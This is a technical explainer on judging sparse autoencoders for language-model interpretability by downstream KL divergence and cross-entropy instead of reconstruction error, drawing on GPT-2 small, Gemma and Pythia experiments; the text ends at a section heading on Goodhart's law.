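# Judging sparse autoencoders by downstream loss instead of reconstruction error

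## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do, and why reconstruction error can mislead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to study what the larger one represents. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which the model's layers update one after another. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments below, this vector has 768 entries. The last layer converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

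A single entry of the vector rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, with only a few features active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE should recover those directions from the sum without labels.

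### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, and $z$ holds the $n$ latents, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The output $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions plus a constant. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

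The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term, averaged over tokens, is the reconstruction error (MSE). The second term sums the latents' activations and pushes most of them to zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, measures the resulting sparsity. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the others. L0 then equals $k$ by construction, so the loss can be the squared error alone. JumpReLU, another common variant, gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly.

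Researchers often divide the MSE by the error of a predictor that always outputs the mean activation, so a normalised MSE of 0.1 means the SAE explains 90% of the variance. They usually compare two SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve.

Neither term of the loss refers to what the language model does with the activation afterwards. To find that out, one splices the SAE in: its output replaces the original activation during a forward pass, and the later layers run on the replacement. Let $p$ be the next-token distribution of the original model and $q$ that of the model with the SAE spliced in. The two standard measurements, in the form that *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, are

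$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log q(t_{n+1} \mid t_{\le n}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the model's ordinary loss on real text. The cross-entropy increase is the spliced model's loss minus the original model's loss on the same text, and loss recovered rescales that increase against an ablated model. KL divergence compares the two models' full next-token distributions and is zero only when the distributions match. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, describes a spliced model that gives the correct token the same probability as before but ranks different tokens at the top. This raises KL divergence but leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

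### Variance and effect on the output

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest case against reconstruction error, arguing that "current SAEs focus on the wrong goal". How much a feature contributes to squared error may have little to do with how much it contributes to the model's behaviour. Because an SAE has a fixed number of latents and a limit on how many can be active, training on MSE can fill the dictionary with directions that the later layers barely use. The mismatch would be harmless if activations contained a small, finite set of true features and the SAE had room for all of them, since minimising MSE would then find the important features along with the rest.

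As an extreme example of this problem, suppose activations vary independently along two perpendicular directions, $a$ and $b$, with mean zero. Direction $a$ has variance 9 and no effect on the logits, while $b$ has variance 1 and completely determines them. An SAE with a single latent (which may take either sign, for simplicity) has to leave out one of the two directions.

| The latent keeps | Variance explained | Effect on the predictions |
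|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 90% | behaviour lost |
| $b$ | 10% | behaviour preserved |

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by $4b$. On an input where $b = 1$, the original model gives the first token a probability of 98%. Splicing in the SAE that keeps $a$ makes the probability 50% on every input, and the KL divergence on this input is about 0.60. With the SAE that keeps $b$, the KL divergence is zero, but training on MSE selects the SAE that keeps $a$.

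Braun and colleagues found something close to direction $a$ in GPT-2 small. They took the direction of greatest variance in the activations before layer 10 and, at every position after the first, replaced each activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. This hardly changed the model's outputs. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any other of the top 30 directions of variance. Yet a local SAE, which is trained only to reconstruct its own layer's activations, reproduced this direction faithfully. On a map of latent directions, one region consisted of latents pointing away from this direction. The local SAE had 593 latents there, while an SAE they trained on the model's output together with its later activations had two. The match with the toy example is imperfect, because the direction's high variance comes largely from outliers at the first position in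 a text. The experiment did not alter that position, and both SAEs reproduced the direction almost perfectly there. At the other positions, the local SAE was preserving detail that hardly mattered for the prediction.

### The general form of the mismatch

The example generalises with a short calculation. Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the SAE's error on one activation. If the error is small, it changes the logits by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The next step is to expand the KL divergence in the change of the logits, as *IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, does in full. At zero change the divergence is zero. Its gradient is $q - p$, which is also zero there because the two distributions coincide. The first term to survive is the quadratic one, whose matrix of second derivatives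 is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. Substituting $J\delta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} F J.$$

The quantity $(J\delta)^{\top}F(J\delta)$ is the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. It is therefore zero for an error that raises every logit equally, and small for an error that moves only the logits of very improbable tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the later layers does not contribute to $G$, because the term containing it is multiplied by the gradient, which is zero, so $J^{\top}FJ$ is the exact second derivative at zero error.

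Squared error is $\delta^{\top} I \delta$, with the identity matrix where $G$ should be, so it penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) calls this an "objective-metric mismatch" and notes that directions that $J$ maps to zero have no first-order effect on the output. The paper offers the mismatch as motivation and does not compute $G$ in its experiments, so its results on how SAEs scale across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models do not measure the mismatch's size.

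Variance affects which directions an SAE drops. Omitting a direction increases MSE by the variance of the activations along it. It increases KL by roughly that variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the direction, and in the two-direction example the sensitivity to $a$ is zero.

The formula implies that the two measures agree when $G$ is close to a multiple of the identity over the directions in which the errors fall, so that the model is about equally sensitive to all of them. They also agree when the SAEs being compared leave errors of the same shape that differ only in overall size. Very good reconstruction also ensures a small KL divergence, since to second order the divergence cannot exceed half the largest eigenvalue of $G$ times the squared error. There is no similar lower bound, because a large squared error can leave the output unchanged.

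Gao and colleagues report agreement of this kind. When they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, MSE followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. SAEs from one family at one sparsity plausibly make errors of similar shape, which would satisfy the second condition. The relation differed between designs. At an L0 of 128 and the same MSE, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions. The relation also did not hold when they changed $k$ after training. MSE is thus a fair guide for comparing sizes of the same SAE design, but a weaker one for comparing designs.

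The expansion holds only for small errors, and SAE errors can be large. In the two-token example, an error of 0.1 in $b$ starting from $b = 0$ gives a KL divergence of 0.0199, close to the formula's 0.02. Removing $b$ entirely at $b = 1$ gives 0.60, while the formula gives 0.14. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the neglected remainder as on the order of the cube of the perturbation's length. The formula explains why reconstruction error and downstream loss can disagree, but the reliable way to measure a particular SAE's downstream loss is to splice it into the model and run the model.

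### Comparing SAE errors with random errors of the same size

Gurnee ran the most direct test of whether the length of an error determines its effect. The test used 2 million tokens of text and SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small, with 32 latents per activation entry. For each activation, Gurnee drew a random point at the same distance from the original as the SAE's output, so that both had the same squared error, and then replaced the original with each in turn. The SAE's output produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random point did, depending on the layer, and a rise in cross-entropy 2 to 4 times as high. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

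SAE outputs tend to be too short, but this does not explain the gap. Shrinking the original activation to the SAE output's length had almost no effect on the predictions, so the direction of the error was responsible. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it did not come from errors accumulating over a text. Compared with 500 random points for the same token, some SAE outputs did about as well as the random average and others did far worse.

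Gurnee called the errors pathological but also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Random errors are spread evenly over all directions, whereas real activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations occupy only 500 dimensions of a 1,000-dimensional space and the model ignores the rest. Half of a random error's squared length then has no effect on the model's output. If the model is equally sensitive to the 500 directions it does use, an SAE error of the same length confined to those directions has twice the KL divergence for that reason alone. A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested that the gap might even be evidence in favour of SAEs, because an SAE that had found the right directions would make errors along the ones later layers use, and those errors would do more damage than random ones. Gurnee replied that, if so, the SAE's output should always be among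 the most damaging points at its distance from the original activation, and often it was not.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with two better-matched kinds of random error. One was the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. They confirmed Gurnee's gap for evenly spread random errors, but most of it disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched errors, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), whose perturbations partly subtracted the original activation. A later edit to Heimersheim and Mendel's report lowers the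 confidence in its findings on sensitive directions.

Later papers describe this exchange inconsistently. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears under the better baseline, a somewhat stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim made. Zaher and colleagues were still citing the several-fold gap in 2026. "Pathological" is probably the wrong word for SAE errors, because they do about as much damage as other errors of their size that lie in directions in which activations really vary. The errors are still systematic, however. Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors with a linear function of the original activation, so an SAE repeatedly misses much the same directions.

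The correction changes little about how reliable MSE is. Evenly spread errors and covariance-matched errors of the same length have the same squared error but differ widely in KL divergence.

### What a low error permits in the dictionary

MSE is an unreliable measure of the quality of an SAE's output. Researchers mostly want the latents, and a low MSE is even weaker evidence of their quality.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) observed feature splitting, in which one latent is replaced by several that each cover a smaller part of the data as the dictionary grows. In Braun and colleagues' example from GPT-2 small, a local SAE had separate latents for the word "by" in "led by", "killed by", "stop by" and "Posted by". Each split can lower the reconstruction error, but the error doesn't show whether the model itself makes these distinctions, though some of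 them may well help to predict the next word.

Gao and colleagues consider the extreme case of splitting, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It can place latents densely throughout the activation space and reproduce every activation perfectly. This gives it the best possible MSE at the lowest possible L0, but it explains nothing because it is only a list of points. For the same reason, MSE is an unfair way to compare dictionaries of different sizes, because more latents loosen the bottleneck and make a given error easier to reach. Downstream loss has the same problem. Perfect reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the infinitely wide SAE also has a KL divergence of zero.

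Reconstruction error can be low before training has settled on a particular dictionary. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited compute, the reconstruction loss could look converged while the similarity between the dictionaries was within 1.5% of the level for random ones. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar.

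Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a wrong dictionary can have a lower MSE than the correct one. They built synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular features with correlated firing, 11 of them active on average, so they knew the correct dictionary. They then trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features, but the SAE's MSE was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. A researcher who compared the two on a plot of MSE against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

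The two-feature case of their proof, in which only one latent may be active at a time, shows why. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%, always at strength 1, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.40. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards the second feature increases the error slightly in the first case but reduces it much more in the second, so the average falls to about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum in such cases, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there. They also argue that the problem is widespread, because classifiers built on a few latents worked best at an L0 of around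 200 in the language models they tested, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The toy data have no later layers to run, so the experiment did not measure downstream loss and does not show that using it would have led to a better choice. There is some reason to doubt that it would have. If the output depends on both features, a tilted latent also restores part of the missing feature's effect on the logits. If the model is also equally sensitive to both features, the second-order formula gives the tilted latent the same advantage that squared error does.

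## Measuring downstream loss and reporting it properly

A researcher can measure an SAE's downstream loss in six steps.

1. Choose text that the SAE did not see in training.
2. Run the original model on it and record the next-token probabilities and the loss at every position.
3. Run the model again with the SAE spliced in at every position. If the SAE works on rescaled activations, undo the rescaling first.
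4. Compute the KL divergence and the change in cross-entropy at each position, and average both over the text.
5. Repeat this for SAEs trained at several levels of sparsity, which gives a curve of downstream loss against L0.
6. Compare the curves of different designs at equal L0 and equal width (the number of latents), on the same layer of the same model.

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) specify their evaluation in full in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. They test an SAE that they fine-tuned from an existing one and whose activation function is a trainable ratio of two polynomials. Their test text is web documents cut into 128-token windows, each starting with a beginning-of-text marker. They exclude such special tokens from the averages. They compute MSE and L0 on about 4.1 million tokens and cross-entropy on 409,600. Window length matters because splicing alters every position, and the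 model processes later tokens using the altered earlier ones. Gao and colleagues used 64-token windows and warn that these may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Matching L0 takes some work, because a sparsity penalty controls it only indirectly. Gao and colleagues interpolated between the SAEs they had trained, while Yin and colleagues adjusted the target and retrained, up to three times, to bring L0 within about 1% of the original SAE's. Sometimes it is fairer to match training compute than width. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design that takes up to 1.5 times as much compute to train, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Their results also show why comparing SAEs at a single L0 is not enough. In some layers the downstream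 score did not rise steadily with L0, which they attributed to difficulties in training, so a comparison at one L0 could easily have used a poorly trained SAE.

### KL divergence or cross-entropy increase

The two measures in step 4 can disagree about whether the SAE did any damage at all. Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the spliced model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the first token is the correct one. The cross-entropy falls from $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ to $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, a drop of 0.588 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). By this measure the SAE has improved the model. The KL divergence is

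$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511,$$

which shows that the prediction has changed a great deal.

If the second token had been correct, the cross-entropy would have risen by 1.609 nats. When each token turns out correct half the time, as the original model predicts, the average rise is $(1.609 - 0.588)/2 = 0.511$, the same as the KL divergence. In general, let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token in the text. The expected cross-entropy increase is then

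$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p).$$

The increase in loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ if the original model's predictions $p$ match the text exactly. It is negative if the spliced model's predictions $q$ are closer to the text than $p$ is. Over a whole corpus, decreases in loss on some tokens offset increases on others, so the average increase can be small even when the loss on individual tokens changes a lot.

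KL divergence is the better measure of whether an SAE is faithful to the model, because it penalizes any change to the model's predictions, even one that happens to improve them. Cross-entropy has practical advantages. It needs only the probability of the correct token, and it can be compared with the losses of other language models.

In practice the two often give the same ranking. These are Yin and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small:

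| SAE | L0 | MSE (×100) | Cross-entropy increase | KL | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 24,576 latents | 51 | 21.42 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 98.6% |
| Rational, tuned from it | 52 | 20.78 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 99.0% |
| TopK, 32,768 latents | 32 | 29.44 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 98.9% |
| Rational, tuned from it | 32 | 26.70 | 0.096 | 0.117 | 99.0% |

The KL divergence exceeds the cross-entropy increase by about 0.02 nats in every row. Results are directly comparable only within each pair, because the first pair uses the activations entering layer 6 and the second uses those leaving it.

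A paper should also state the direction of the divergence. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training penalty against feature splitting, puts the spliced model's distribution first. In the two-token example this gives 0.368 instead of 0.511. The usual direction penalises a spliced model more for assigning too little probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. The reverse penalises it more for assigning too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the original.

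### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

An increase of 0.142 nats means little to most readers, so many papers convert it into loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{abl}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}.$$

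The three terms are the losses of the ablated, spliced and original models. Ablation usually means setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a large sample of text (mean ablation). A score of 1 means the spliced model's loss equals the original's, and a score of 0 means the SAE does no better than ablation.

An SAE scores higher when it is compared with a worse ablated model. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.139 nats, and one SAE raised it by 0.145. Uniform guessing over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of 10.825, which is 7.686 higher than GPT-2 small's. Against that baseline, the SAE scores $1 - 0.145/7.686$, or 98.1%. Against a milder ablation with a loss of, say, 5.139, the same SAE scores $1 - 0.145/2$, or 92.8%.

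Zero ablation is especially lenient in the residual stream, the running activation vector to which each layer adds its output, because it erases everything the earlier layers have computed. In Yin and colleagues' results, a loss increase of 0.142 nats corresponds to 98.6% recovered, which implies that zero ablation raises GPT-2 small's loss by about 10 nats and makes the model worse than uniform guessing. In Pythia-160m, another small language model, zero ablation raises the loss by about 7.3 nats. One ReLU SAE on that model recovered 94.5% of the loss but still raised it by 0.404 nats, which means the spliced model gave the correct token about a third less probability than the original did, on a geometric average.

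Zeroing the output of a single attention layer leaves the rest of the residual stream intact and usually raises loss much less, so the same increase in loss from an SAE would give a lower loss-recovered score. Percentages from different models, layers or ablations are therefore not comparable. For a single layer and ablation, loss recovered ranks SAEs exactly as the cross-entropy increase does, so the choice of baseline cannot reverse a result such as Rajamanoharan and colleagues'.

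Loss recovered can exceed 1, because splicing in an autoencoder can lower cross-entropy below the original model's. Jin and colleagues interpret a value of 1 or more as a loss no higher than the original's. They report full recovery on Gemma-2-2B for every design they tested except one. They also computed a KL score, which similarly compares the spliced model's divergence from the original with the zero-ablated model's. For three of the designs with full recovery, this score was about 0.96 at an L0 of 100, so the spliced models' predictions still differed from the original's.

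A percentage is most useful when reported with the raw increase in loss, the original loss and the ablated loss, because readers can then recompute it against another baseline.

### Compute-equivalent loss

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. When Gao and colleagues spliced their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues consider this compute comparison the more natural measure.

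The measure relies on a scaling law, a curve showing how the loss of similar language models falls as training compute grows. One fits the curve to several models, finds the compute at which it reaches the spliced model's loss, and divides that by the original model's compute. For example, suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05 and splicing raises it by 12%, from 2.00 to 2.24 nats. The equivalent compute is then $1.12^{-20}$, or about 10%, of the original compute. With an exponent of −0.1, the same rise would give $1.12^{-10}$, or about 32%.

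A modest error in the scaling law can thus change the answer severalfold, and a precise fit is hard to get because it requires a series of models that share an architecture and training method, all tested on the same text with the same window length. Gao and colleagues had smaller models from the GPT-4 family, but someone studying a single open model may have nothing comparable. They lacked the compute to train their largest SAE to convergence, so their design could do better than the 10% figure. The figure also doesn't mean that the spliced GPT-4 behaves like the smaller model, since two models can have the same average loss and fail on different texts.

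### When MSE predicts downstream loss

Calculating MSE takes less compute than running the rest of the model. Within one SAE design at a fixed L0, MSE is a usable substitute for downstream loss, because Gao and colleagues' power law makes it possible to estimate downstream loss at other widths after measuring it at a few.

Yin and colleagues' results show how much the relation between MSE and cross-entropy can differ between activation functions. In the first pair of the GPT-2 small table, the trainable activation lowered MSE by only 3.0% but reduced the cross-entropy increase by 28.9%. They also compared six pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160m at an L0 of about 20, and in three of them the SAE with the lower MSE had the higher cross-entropy increase. The largest of these three differences was between 0.353 and 0.361 nats, so they may be partly noise. Large improvements in MSE did carry over to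 cross-entropy. For a ReLU SAE on the same model with an L0 of about 500, the new activation cut MSE by 75% and the cross-entropy increase by 84%.

Gao and colleagues tested whether shrinkage explains the difference between ReLU and TopK SAEs. They kept the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed and adjusted only the latents' activations to minimise MSE. This improved both reconstruction and downstream loss but closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from the dictionary directions and from which latents are active.

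Gao and colleagues found that raising a TopK SAE's $k$ slightly after training improved MSE, but raising it further made MSE substantially worse. The effect on downstream loss was milder, so MSE alone would make such an SAE look more damaging than it is. The researchers largely removed the problem by training on $k$ and $4k$ at once, giving the $4k$ term an eighth of the weight of the $k$ term, though this made performance at $k$ slightly worse.

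### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE can score without learning the model's features. They trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values.

The first experiment used synthetic activations with known features: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, the ordinary TopK SAE, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mostly the frequent ones.

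For real activations they used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens at L0 values from 80 to 320, and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at or above 0.8.
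- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

When Korznikov and colleagues spliced these SAEs into the model, the frozen decoder and frozen encoder were modestly worse than fully trained SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence. The soft-frozen decoder closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. That last comparison is a generous one, since it sets soft-frozen versions of newer designs against an older design that reconstructs less well. The paper plots the two downstream measures without tabulating them. It does tabulate other results, including these for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160:

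| SAE | Variance explained | Single-latent probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe tests whether one latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing others. On a fourth test, in which a language model predicts from a short description when a latent will be active, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

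Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. The frozen decoder gave the best baseline result for probing and the soft-frozen decoder gave the best for editing, but neither did well on both. Across all layers and designs, with three random seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It explained significantly more variance in all 30, so the random parts could be detected consistently from reconstruction error. The frozen decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, against 15% for the trained SAE, a much wider gap than the "modest" one in downstream loss. Downstream loss seems no better than MSE for detecting a random dictionary.

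The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted angle of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment with most features, but partial alignment can still help a lot. From the same kind of random start, a fully frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance, and letting each direction turn by just 18 degrees raised this to 69%. The fully frozen baselines are therefore stronger evidence that a respectable score does not require a learned dictionary.

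Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that latents might represent features in groups, so that tests of single latents miss what training adds. They answer that researchers label and manipulate latents one at a time, and that in probes on five latents the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3–8%. They present the results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports that criticism with an experiment that randomised the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights had reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models.

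For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and examining the gap on each measure separately. For downstream loss, this means comparing the SAE's loss with that of an SAE of the same size and sparsity that has a random dictionary, which is a more demanding reference point than zero ablation.

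## Training an autoencoder on downstream loss

If downstream loss is the better measure of an SAE's output, it makes sense to train on it. Braun and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, comparing three losses while keeping the SAE design and sparsity penalty the same.

### The three losses

Suppose the SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. The standard local loss is squared error plus an L1 sparsity penalty with strength $\phi$.

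The end-to-end loss keeps the penalty but replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the predictions of the spliced model, $q$, and those of the original model, $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \phi\,\|z\|_1.$$

The gradient passes back through the language model's later layers to the SAE. The model's weights stay frozen, so only changes to the SAE can reduce the loss.

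The third loss adds the reconstruction error at every later layer, where $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ in the original and spliced runs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2.$$

The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can discard some detail that later layers do not use. How much it can discard is limited because the residual stream carries much of any error forward to later layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may bring back some features of little functional importance.

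### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream entering layer 6, counting layers from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 for every entry of the activation vector, and trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues trained each kind at a range of sparsity penalties, then chose three SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases for closer study:

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
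|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At an L0 of roughly 40, the cross-entropy increase was 0.228 for a local SAE, 0.099 for an end-to-end one and 0.124 for one with the later-layer terms. An appendix to the paper lists increases for the same SAEs that differ by 0.001, a negligible difference. The local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the predictions equally well. A latent counts as live if it is active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

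Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training text noticeably improved the local SAE's curve of loss against L0, so the gap remained. The results were similar at layers 2 and 10 and in a tiny model trained on simple stories.

The difference in live latents is weaker evidence because the counts partly depend on training settings. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents in all three kinds of SAE and, up to a point, barely worsened L0 or cross-entropy.

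Braun and colleagues report that, across layers, end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as local ones. At layer 6, on a single GPU, the local SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes and the two end-to-end SAEs took about 11 hours 20 minutes each. The later-layer terms added only a few minutes.

To check that the latents remained interpretable, they had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation of each latent from five examples and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict the latent's activations from that explanation. They scored about 200 latents per SAE and compared local SAEs with those trained on the later-layer terms. At similar L0, there was no significant difference at any of the three layers. At similar cross-entropy increase, the SAEs with later-layer terms scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. In this second comparison, the SAEs with later-layer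 terms also had a much lower L0, which may explain their higher scores. Training on downstream loss seems to have made the SAEs sparser without making their latents harder to interpret, but it did not make latents easier to explain at a given sparsity.

### Reaching the same output by another route

The end-to-end SAE in the table raised cross-entropy no more than the local SAE did, but its reconstruction error was much higher at every later layer. The spliced model therefore reached similar predictions through different intermediate activations, and possibly through different computations. For example, an SAE could learn a direction that triggers a later-layer operation the original model uses for another purpose.

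The end-to-end SAE's outputs differ from the original activations partly because they are shorter. After the first position in a text, they had on average 31% of the original activations' length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. The sparsity penalty encourages this shrinkage, and later layers can largely undo it because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each layer. The shrinkage still matters because each layer adds its output to the stream, and that output is now too large relative to the shrunken stream. Correcting for length greatly improved the end-to-end SAE's match with the original activations but left the overall pattern the same.

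Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, even though changing the seed hardly affected L0 or cross-entropy. Two local SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar latents.

The two-direction example from earlier shows how this can happen. The logits depend only on $b$, so a latent that points along $b$ preserves the predictions perfectly. So does a latent that points along $b + 3a$, provided its activation restores the right amount of $b$. Both give the same KL divergence, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.32. (An L1 penalty would favour the first, since a tilted direction of unit length needs a larger activation, but TopK would not.) Training on KL alone therefore doesn't determine how far a latent points along directions that the model ignores.

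Adding the later-layer terms mostly fixed the problem. Reconstruction error in later layers came very close to the local SAE's, and SAEs trained from different seeds again learned similar latents. Many of these latents resembled the local SAE's, but another group pointed in very different directions.

### Does Goodhart's law apply?

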